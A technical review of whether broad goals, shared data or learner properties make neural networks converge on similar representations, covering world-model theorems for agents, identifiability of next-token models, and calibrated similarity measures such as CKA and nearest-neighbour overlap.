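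Myopic agents still need to know something about the world, because a perfect myopic agent must choose the action most likely to lead to its goal state. Its choices therefore show whether the left-hand or the right-hand lever works better, but not how well either one works.

A few deeper goals can do much better. The first theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every composite goal up to depth $n$, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only $n$ of them. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. The number of goals his proof uses grows in proportion to $n$, while the total number of composite goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially. His error bound also shrinks faster, at a rate of $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

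The goals in his proof offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. In the example with the door, the agent might have to choose between one press that opens it and three presses in a row that do not. If $P$ is 0.3, three failures have a probability of 0.343, so a perfect agent chooses the failures. When the alternative is four failures, with a probability of 0.240, it chooses the single success. These two choices show that $P$ lies between 0.276 and 0.318, which is more than a million myopic goals would reveal about it.

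These reductions apply to one transition at a time. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and an agent can be competent at bets about one door without knowing anything about another. The goals have to cover the whole table to force an agent to learn all of it.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated world of this size, again using runs of successes and failures. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of depth 50, and it levelled off at 0.031 from depth 200 onwards. For agents with 500 steps,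 it never fell below 0.155, presumably because deeper goals reveal an agent's knowledge more precisely but cannot reveal what the agent never learned.

The procedure worked even though the agents did not meet the theorem's conditions. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so no failure rate below 1 held for all goals, and only the average failure rate was low. But the agents were model-based, and each planned with a transition table it had estimated from its experience. The experiment shows that one can recover such a table from behaviour, though it does not test whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

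### Convergence between two agents

The theorem concerns a single agent, but it can be applied to two. If both agents meet the bound in the same world, each one's estimate of a transition probability is close to the true value, so their estimates are also close to each other. With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and $n = 201$, each estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, so the two differ by at most 0.10.

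The agents do not need to share any goals. If one learned only bets about 100 presses of each button and the other only bets about 101, both would still have to encode nearly the same probabilities. Breadth, in the sense of separating power, provably produces convergence here.

The agents converge on the structure of the world. If the door opened with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, the same goals would make both agents converge on 0.8. The result is consistent with the claim that goals and structure together produce convergence, but it does not show whether goals alone could do so in a structureless world. Even the experiment's random world has structure in the relevant sense, because a single transition probability determines the answers to dozens of different bets.

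How much agreement to expect between agents depends on the range of goals they are competent at. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic, memoryless agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which it does worse. We therefore can't assume that a realistic agent of this kind keeps a fixed failure rate as the goal depth $n$ grows, so we can't extract an arbitrarily accurate world model from it by using deeper goals.

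Lu and colleagues propose examining one transition at a time. They define a set of goals as specific to a transition if the best achievable chance of success depends on that transition's probability and no other transition's. This is close to separating power, since it identifies the part of the world that a set of goals depends on. If an agent does well enough on a suitable set of such goals, its policy must encode that probability accurately, whatever the agent does elsewhere. But certifying a transition this way requires knowing its true probability, or a good estimate of it, beforehand.

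They also tried this in a maze with 625 states. The agent took near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. Two agents with different strengths might have accurate knowledge of different parts of the same maze. The guarantee of agreement would then cover only the parts that both know well.

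### Content and format

The *content* of a representation is the information one can recover from it, and its *format* is how that information is arranged. Separating power and the theorem about agents both concern content, while alignment scores also depend on format.

Suppose two agents know three transition probabilities exactly: 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. One stores the probabilities, and the other stores their log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which are 0, 2.20 and 4.60. Both have the same information, because either set of numbers can be calculated from the other. But the 0.9 transition is closest to the 0.99 transition in the first agent's representation and to the 0.5 transition in the second's, so the agents would appear to disagree if we compared nearest neighbours.

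The theorem does not require an agent to store a number for each probability. The observer recovers $P$ from the agent's choices on many separate bets, and each choice shows only whether one outcome is likely enough compared with another. An agent could make all of these choices by looking them up in a long list. The observer could work out $P$ from where the entries switch from "right" to "left", but nothing in the agent's activity during any one bet would have to correspond to $P$. Richens and colleagues argue that the agent's activations must encode a world model, since the policy is a function of them. That could still be true if the information were spread over the activations for many different goals. They also state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

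The number of goals may matter here. In a small world, an agent could store a list with a few dozen entries for each transition, but not one that covers every composite goal of depth 50. To be competent at all of those goals, it needs a more compact method, and estimating the transition probabilities is an obvious one. It is therefore plausible that agents with many goals develop similar formats as well as similar content. The theorem does not prove this, and two compact methods could still differ, for example if one stores probabilities and the other stores log-odds.

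### Goals about things the agent cannot see

The original theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result also holds for agents with partial or even useless observations, as long as the goals refer to the true states. This is possible because the bets have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all its attempts, so it needs knowledge only for its first step, when it chooses a side. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

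The result can fail if the goals refer to observations rather than states. If all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for every such goal without knowing anything about the transitions between states. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* shows that in partially observed worlds that return to a starting point from time to time, an agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must still encode a predictive model, but it is a model of how observations follow one another.

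This limits what one can infer about systems that observe the world differently, such as a language model and a vision model. If each system's goals concern only what it can observe, even very broad goals might lead the two to different models of the same world. Huh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that observation loses no information.

### Changing the environment instead of the goal

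Worlds can differ in ways that don't affect how an agent should pursue any of the goals in the theorem. Suppose that a relay and a lamp are always on or off together, and that the agent's actions affect both at once. The relay might control the lamp, or the lamp might control the relay through a light sensor. The transition probabilities can be the same either way, since they give only how likely each combination is after each action. An agent can use them to plan perfectly for any composite goal without having to learn which device controls the other.

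The difference matters when someone changes the environment. If a technician removes the bulb, the relay keeps working in one world and stops in the other. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent with bounded losses under a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For optimal agents, the causal model is exact.

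Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A wide range of environments, like a wide range of goals, can therefore force agents to share a world model. Two agents with many goals in one fixed environment may agree on every transition probability and still differ over what causes what, but exposure to enough changes in the environment would force them to agree on causes too.

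## Whether next-token prediction lets goals and environment vary separately

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Under this objective, a researcher can't give a model more goals without also changing its training data.

### The minimum of the loss

Let $x$ be the beginning of a text, $y$ the token that follows it, $p$ the distribution of the training text and $q$ the model's prediction. The next-token loss is

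$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\log q(y \mid x)],$$

averaged over all positions in the text. For a single context $x$, the expected loss is the sum of two terms:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text and the model, which is zero if $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ for every token and positive otherwise. For example, if "yes" follows a context 75 per cent of the time and "no" the rest, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.56, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 0.65.

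The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the conditional distribution of the data in every context that occurs. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) points out that a real model needs enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and effective optimisation to reach this minimum.

### Adding a task to a corpus

A corpus that contains several tasks is a weighted mixture. If task $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the corpus and has distribution $p_k$, the best prediction is

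$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)}.$$

This is an average of the tasks' next-token distributions, in which a task counts for more if it often produces the context $x$. A new task changes the average in contexts it shares with the old tasks and also introduces contexts of its own. Adding it leaves the formula for the loss unchanged but gives the model a new distribution to match, unless the task repeats the old mixture.

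Suppose there are four towns with two hidden attributes.

| Town | On the coast? | In the north? |
|---|---|---|
| Alba | yes | yes |
| Brin | yes | no |
| Corm | no | yes |
| Dael | no | no |

One corpus consists of three-token sentences about the coast, such as "Brin coast yes". In a second corpus, half of the sentences are about the north instead, such as "Brin north no". A perfect model makes these predictions:

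| Context | Coast questions only | Both question types |
|---|---|---|
| Brin | "coast" (1) | "coast" (0.5), "north" (0.5) |
| Brin coast | "yes" (1) | "yes" (1) |
| Brin north | context never occurs | "no" (1) |

The smallest possible loss per sentence rises from 0 to 0.69, because nobody can predict which question comes next. More importantly, the second question type is the model's only source of information about which towns are in the north, so a researcher who adds it to give the model another goal also enriches the model's environment. Likewise, a researcher who adds plain statements about latitude to enrich the environment also gives the model another goal, because the model has to predict the words of those statements.

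If two models trained on both question types are more aligned than two trained on only one, the extra questions may have forced the models to distinguish all four towns, or they may have given the text enough information to distinguish them. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because adding the questions both adds goals and changes the data environment.

### One goal or many

On one reading, a language model has a single goal, next-token prediction, and applies it to rich data. A researcher can replace the training text with any other text without changing the objective, so anything specific the model learns must come from the data. On the other reading, the model has as many goals as the text contains tasks, since it can't reliably predict the answers to sums without learning arithmetic.

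Researchers' writing gives some support to both readings. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls next-word prediction "massively multi-task learning" and, soon after, "an extremely simple task". In lecture slides, he writes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracies on separate tasks and notes that performance improves at different rates on different tasks. The different rates are a reason to treat the tasks as separate goals, but they presumably also depend on how often each task occurs in the text, which is a fact about the data.

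*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines a task as a type of data that a model learns to process within a fixed learning paradigm, so next-token prediction on Shakespeare and on computer code are two tasks. Since a new kind of text is automatically a new task, this definition can't be used to determine whether the text or the task is responsible for convergence.

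The loss doesn't settle the matter either. In the corpus with both question types, each of the eight possible sentences is equally common, and one can write the total loss as

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{coast}} + L_{\text{north}}\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(L_{\text{Alba}} + L_{\text{Brin}} + L_{\text{Corm}} + L_{\text{Dael}}\right),$$

or as an average over all eight sentences. The model then has one goal, two, four or eight. These expressions are equal for every setting of the weights, so they have the same gradient. Two researchers who disagreed about the number of goals, but used the same initial weights and the same batches of text, would end up with identical networks.

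Measuring separating power avoids the problem of counting goals. The answers in the first corpus divide the towns into two groups, and those in the second into four, however one describes the objective. But separating power is a property of the text as much as of the goals, so it doesn't help determine how much each contributes to convergence.

### When equal predictions imply equal representations

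If two models reach the minimum loss on the same corpus, they make the same predictions. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which they must also have the same representations, up to some simple transformation.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove such a theorem for models of the form

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}.$$

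Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's representation of the context $x$, and $g(y)$ is the output vector for the token $y$. Both are $M$-dimensional. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, as do many image classifiers.

Suppose that a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, makes the same predictions. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is then the same in both models. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

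$$\left(g(a)-g(b)\right)\cdot f(x) = \left(g'(a)-g'(b)\right)\cdot f'(x).$$

Now take $M$ pairs of tokens. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the $M$ differences in the first model, and $G'$ the same for the second. Then $G^\top f(x) = G'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = (G'^\top)^{-1} G^\top f(x)$$

for every context. A single linear map therefore turns all of the first model's representations into the second's.

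This works under a condition called *diversity*. Roeder and colleagues' version requires $M$ pairs of tokens whose differences $g(a)-g(b)$ are linearly independent, and likewise in the second model, so there must be at least $M+1$ possible outputs. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the condition for one model. The representations $f(x)$ of all contexts must span the $M$-dimensional space, and so must the differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ from some fixed token $y_0$. GPT-2 can easily meet the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

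Marconato and colleagues also prove a theorem that doesn't require diversity or equal numbers of dimensions. Two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect the predictions are related by a linear map. The other parts can differ in any way.

These results concern perfect models. Marconato and colleagues note that a model with a fixed number of dimensions may be unable to represent the true distribution. Models of this form also give every sequence a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text. The theorems cover only models that share a vocabulary.

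### Linear maps and alignment

The linear map may stretch one direction more than another, which can lower CKA. Suppose one model represents four contexts as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second model multiplies the first coordinate of each representation by ten and divides the first coordinate of every output vector by ten. The two models make identical predictions, but their CKA is only 0.71. With a hundred equally important directions instead of two, stretching one of them far enough would reduce CKA to about 0.1.

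Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result that is closer to what CKA measures. It covers earlier layers of networks with identifiable outputs. Two trained copies of such a network have representations that match up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift), which doesn't affect CKA. The match holds to within an error of

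$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that don't depend on the model and $1+L$ bounds how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. The error grows quickly with this distortion. The square root is already 0.14 if $L$ is 0.01, and 0.46 if $L$ is 0.1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on $L$ is difficult to test, though several common training techniques push networks towards meeting it.

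### Whether diversity is a kind of goal breadth

One could treat each pair of tokens as a goal, which is to estimate how much more likely one token is than the other. Diversity then requires $M$ goals whose answers vary independently across contexts, where $M$ is the size of the model's representation. The theorems about multi-task networks have a similar requirement, but their minimum number of independent tasks is the number of hidden dimensions in the world.

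Diversity also has little to do with the number of tasks in the ordinary sense. A classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has one task and can meet the condition with up to 999 dimensions. A model that learns to answer a thousand different yes-or-no questions and predicts nothing else has only two output tokens and one difference between them, so it can't meet the condition with more than one dimension.

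The theorem doesn't support the breadth explanation, mainly because, like Ziyin and Chuang's, it compares models with identical outputs. It doesn't apply to a pair of models where one answers only questions about the coast and the other answers only questions about the north.

The proof doesn't support the world explanation either. It never uses any regularity in the data, so it would hold even if someone had assigned the towns' answers by tossing a coin. Marconato and colleagues make a similar point about the linear patterns they study, which could in principle hold among strings of random characters.

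Nelson and colleagues distinguish *statistical identifiability*, which means that retraining a model gives the same representation each time, from *structural identifiability*, which means that the representation matches the hidden variables that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes the same distinction and notes that Roeder and colleagues' result relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true hidden variables.

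To get from the first property to the second, one has to assume something about how the data arise. "I Predict Therefore I Am" assumes that text depends on hidden concepts $c$, so that

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\,p(c \mid x).$$

The first factor describes how the concepts affect the next token, and the second describes what the context reveals about the concepts. The loss directly rewards a model only for matching the sum. Whether the model also recovers the concepts depends on further assumptions about the two factors.

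### Models that make nearly the same predictions

Real models never match the data exactly, and two models can make nearly the same predictions without having similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) shows how to construct such a pair. In the first model, the output vectors point in different directions around a circle, and each context lies close to the vector of its correct token. The second model places the tokens around the circle in a different order and moves the contexts with them. If the output vectors are long enough, both models give the correct token a probability close to 1, so the KL divergence between them is close to zero. But the two models have different contexts as neighbours, and for some orders no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

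The same construction shows that if each input has only one correct label, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different representations. The answers to the questions about the towns are data of this kind. Nielsen and colleagues also observed substantial differences between similarly accurate networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories.

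Unlikely tokens explain this. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, and the proof of the theorem uses these logarithms.

In a second paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, measure closeness by the models' logits, which are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the conversion to probabilities. A small difference in logits does guarantee representations that are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if every token has at least some minimum probability $\tau$, and even then the bound is weak:

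$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1 in 50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would be compatible with a squared logit distance of more than 23,000.

They also tested the difference in practice. They trained a "teacher" network to classify pictures of birds and to represent attributes such as crest colour. Then they trained "student" networks to imitate the teacher, either by minimising the KL divergence or by matching logits.

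| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear readout of attributes | Linear similarity to teacher (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The first kind of student classified birds slightly better than the teacher did, but its accuracy on the attributes was barely above the chance level of 0.03.

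Minimising the next-token loss amounts to minimising a KL divergence, which gives only a weak reason to expect linear similarity between models' representations. Some researchers have nevertheless observed it in models trained this way, and the 2026 paper suggests that something else contributes, such as what happens early in training. In the 2025 paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations. Properties of the learner may therefore explain some of the convergence that people attribute to goals or to the world.

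### The same inputs with different labels

A direct way to vary goals separately is to keep the inputs the same and change the outputs the model must produce. "Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models" does this by using the same data with different labels for different tasks. "Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks" gives an example with cities. Models trained only on distances arranged the cities in threads, those trained on compass directions arranged them in local clusters, and those trained on triangle areas tended to arrange them in arcs. These patterns remained recognisable across three random seeds.

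Such an experiment holds the entities fixed but not necessarily the information. If a city's name gives no hint of its position, the answers are the only source of information about the map, as they are for Alba and Brin. The answers add no information if the input already determines all of them.

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang et al., 2026), each input is a permutation, an ordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$, and each task is to calculate one of its properties. For example, the permutation (3, 1, 4, 2) has two *descents*, places where the next number is smaller. Since the permutation determines its descents, asking for them adds a goal without adding facts about the world.

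Researchers trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on one property each and compared them on the same 4,096 permutations. The average CKA was 0.14 for pairs of properties with a direct mathematical relation and 0.09 for other pairs. A shared world and shared inputs were therefore not enough to produce high alignment between models that each had one narrow goal.

The models did learn some of the relations between properties. The number of descents of a permutation equals the number of recoils of its inverse. When Meng and colleagues gave one model a permutation and the other its inverse, CKA was higher than when both received the same permutation. Applying the appropriate transformation raised CKA for all eight relations they tested.

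Two other factors still affect the comparison. The first is the structure of the inputs themselves. Linear readouts from an untrained transformer predicted other properties of the permutations slightly better ($R^2$ of 0.215, where 1 would be perfect) than readouts from transformers trained on one property (0.207). The second is the amount of training, which can't stay fixed in every respect when the number of tasks changes. A model with eight tasks instead of four sees half as many examples of each in the same number of steps, or needs twice as many steps to see the same number. Meng and colleagues kept the number of steps constant in their main experiments.

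### The same text with more output heads

A head is a final stage of a network that turns a shared representation into one kind of output. In multi-token prediction, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes it, one head predicts the next token and $K$ further heads predict the tokens after that. Each head has its own loss. The text doesn't change at all, and the extra goals add no information about it, since the probabilities of later tokens follow from the next-token probabilities:

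$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}} p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{1:t+1})\,p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}).$$

The extra heads can still force a model to make more distinctions at a given point. In the corpus with both question types, the token after any town's name is "coast" or "north" with equal probability, so the representation behind this prediction could be the same for all four towns. A second head has to predict the answer before the question appears. The probability of "yes" is 1 for Alba, 0.5 for Brin and Corm, and 0 for Dael, so this head separates the towns into three groups.

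How well the same extra goal separates the towns depends on the composition of the text, specifically how often each question occurs. If three quarters of the questions were about the coast, the probabilities would be 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the second head would separate all four towns. The method also adds parameters and training signal, and the only goals it can add are predictions of later tokens.

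### The same text with the loss on different answers

A researcher could also train two models on identical text but compute the loss on different tokens. If every sentence has the form "Brin coast yes north no", one model's loss could include only the first answer (here "yes") and the other's only the second (here "no").

The models can learn different things from the same text. The first model never has to recall which towns are in the north, and the second answer doesn't affect its training because a language model's predictions depend only on earlier tokens. The second model reads the answer about the coast before it answers about the north, so it is given information that the first model has to recall.

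This leak is smaller if the context contains everything the model needs. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes models that read a randomly generated logic problem, then produce a direct answer and a step-by-step proof as separate outputs. The loss covers only the outputs, because a random problem statement contains nothing worth learning to predict. The aim was to combine the two tasks in one model, but one could instead train a separate model on each output and compare the two models.

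A proof would still provide more training signal than an answer, because it has more tokens and so contributes more to an average over tokens. The models trained stably without a correction for this, though according to the paper, long contexts might require one.

### The same dynamics with different rewards

The usual formalism for agents separates the world, described by transition probabilities, from the goal, defined by rewards. In the same building, one robot might receive a reward for reaching the kitchen and another for reaching its charger.

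The robots will still collect different data, because each spends most of its time moving toward its own reward. To prevent this, a researcher can record one set of random movements and train both robots on it, changing only the rewards attached to each step. Richens and colleagues also trained their agents on random steps.

A reward can also act as an extra sensor, for example if the charger gives a reward only when the power is on and the robot has no other way to detect this. The experiment is cleaner if each reward depends only on things that both robots can already observe. Reward frequency also matters, because a robot with a rare reward has less to learn from in the same recording.

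In this set-up, a researcher can also do the opposite and move the doors while keeping the rewards in the kitchen and at the charger. Next-token prediction does not allow this kind of intervention.

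## Measuring convergence between models

Whether two models appear to have converged depends partly on the inputs a researcher shows them, the layers and score used to compare them, and the score expected from unrelated models. Any of these choices can create or hide an effect of the number of goals.

### Inputs and layers

Both models must receive the same inputs, or matched ones such as a photograph and its caption. The measured convergence also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues measured what share of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours were the same in a vision model and in a language model that read the captions. The median share fell from 9.1 per cent with 256 photographs to 0.85 per cent with 16,384. A larger set contains closer neighbours, so matching the ten nearest requires agreement on finer distinctions. The share was nearly stable when the number of neighbours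 grew in proportion to the number of photographs. Shi and colleagues think this effect of set size at least partly explains a similar collapse reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026).

Preparing the activations differently can reverse a result. In one family of language models, the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, it was −1.00.

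Researchers can compare two models at a layer chosen in advance, such as the middle one, or compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Searching for the best match is common when the models have different architectures, because nobody knows which layers correspond. Models that differ only in their goals have the same architecture, so there is less need to search.

### Linear CKA

Linear CKA is the toy model's alignment score with the centring step included. Put the first model's activations in a table $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the second model to get $Y$. The similarity tables are then $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and the score becomes

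$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), interprets this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Changing a representation's overall scale has no effect on CKA.

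Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to the study of neural networks and defended its sensitivity to stretching in one direction. They argued that the scale of a direction affects how networks learn, and that networks with different initial weights tend to agree on which directions are large. They also used CKA to match layers between ten copies of an image classifier. For 99.3 per cent of layers, the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and about 15 per cent or less for several scores that mostly ignore stretching. CKA did not have this advantage on transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well.

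Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA compares every direction in one model's activity with every direction in the other's and weights each comparison by the variance along both, so directions with little variance have little effect on the score. Two models can therefore share a great deal of information and still score low if that information accounts for little of the variation in their activity.

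### Mutual nearest neighbours

Let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs that model A represents as most similar to input $i$, and $N_B(i)$ the same for model B. With $m$ inputs, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

This score doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or how the model arranges everything beyond them. Two models could give every city the same ten nearest neighbours but place the continents differently.

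### Stitching and probing

Stitching tests whether one model's representation can replace another's. A researcher joins the early layers of model A to the late layers of model B with a small connector, usually a linear map, and trains only the connector. If the combined network does B's task about as well as B does, A's representation contains the information B's late layers require. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching in their work on the Anna Karenina scenario. The method suits models with no task in common because it can test, for example, whether a model trained on distances provides the information required by the late layers of a model trained on angles.

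A researcher can also fit the connector directly to B's activations by least squares and use the quality of the fit as a score, as in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). This score depends on everything in B's activations, including parts that B's late layers never use.

Stitching doesn't detect differences that the connector can undo, such as stretching. It also doesn't detect differences in information that B's task doesn't require, so researchers should stitch in both directions. A powerful connector could do part of the task itself, which is a reason to keep the connector simple and to test it on an untrained network too.

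Probing trains a simple readout, usually linear, to recover a known attribute of each input, such as a city's latitude, from the activations. It tests the content of a representation more than its format, and only for attributes that the researcher thought to include. Recovering an attribute does not show that the model uses it. A linear readout can fit any labels if the activations vary in as many independent directions as there are inputs, so only its accuracy on new inputs counts as evidence.

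### An example with eight animals

Suppose there are eight animals, one for each combination of size (large or small), habitat (land or water) and diet (meat or plants). Each attribute has the value +1 or −1. Model A represents an animal by two numbers, its size times $a$ and its habitat times $b$. Model B uses size times $a$ and diet times $b$. The models therefore share a direction of strength $a$, and each has a private direction of strength $b$.

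The three attributes are uncorrelated, so the only nonzero entry of $Y^\top X$ is $8a^2$, which comes from size. Both $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ have $8a^2$ and $8b^2$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{(8a^2)^2}{(8a^2)^2+(8b^2)^2} = \frac{a^4}{a^4+b^4}.$$

| Measure | $a=1$, $b=2$ | $a=2$, $b=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Shared neighbours, $k=3$ | 0.33 | 1 |
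| Shared neighbours, $k=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Share of A's variance that a linear map from B predicts | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of a size probe on either model | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a habitat probe on model B | 50% | 50% |

The models have the same information in both columns, so a rise in CKA may mean that shared information became more prominent, not that the models newly learned it. For example, a second geometric task might strengthen map coordinates that a model already had. This would be a real effect of the task, but not evidence that the task forced the model to learn about the map.

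The neighbour scores also depend on how prominent each attribute is. When size is the stronger attribute, each animal's three nearest neighbours in both models are the other three animals of the same size, so the overlap is perfect. But the single nearest neighbour shares the animal's habitat in model A and its diet in model B, so it is always a different animal in each model.

### The score to expect from chance

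If one randomly re-pairs the two models' animals in this example, the average CKA is 0.21. The score of 0.06 is therefore below chance. With 800 animals, a hundred of each kind, CKA would still be 0.06 but chance would be only 0.002. In general, as Shi and colleagues show, the average CKA after random re-pairing is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{m-1},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two centred similarity tables.

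*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how centered kernel alignment (CKA) can make large models look more alike than they are. When representations are random, adding units increases their effective dimension, and chance CKA grows roughly with the ratio of units to inputs. In simulations with unrelated representations, it approached 0.8. The problem remains when two models have something in common. If the number of inputs is fixed and the signal and noise both spread over more and more units, measured CKA approaches 1 whatever the true alignment is.

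For $k$ nearest neighbours among $m$ items, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(m-1)$, regardless of the number of units. In the experiment with photographs, this was 3.9 per cent for 256 photographs and 0.06 per cent for 16,384. The measured overlap fell from 9.1 to 0.85 per cent, but rose from about 2 to about 14 times the level expected by chance.

Picking the best-matching pair of layers also inflates the score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models and found higher best-layer scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

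Their remedy is permutation calibration. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a photograph is paired with a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle applies to all layers at once. After at least 200 shuffles, they pool the shuffled scores with the real score $s$ and find the threshold $\tau$ that separates off the top 5 per cent. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

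$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

For example, suppose two small models score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent advantage of the large models disappears.

### Which trends survive calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. They calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's performance.

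| Score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

A version of CKA that emphasises small distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that more capable models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbours, but not at the same distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

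*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the result about neighbours but objects to the conclusion that convergence is only local. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Because the two scores differ in both respects, the paper adds a third that is global but ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a model's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

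After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. The paper then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links when their lengths differed between the two models. At a moderately strict setting, the scores fell to 5.8 per cent of their original value for neighbours and 5.5 per cent for trees. The size of this fall isn't very informative, because at that setting a 1 per cent difference in length reduces a link's weight by almost two thirds. The growth with model size also flattened, which is more informative, so the two papers' findings on distances agree.

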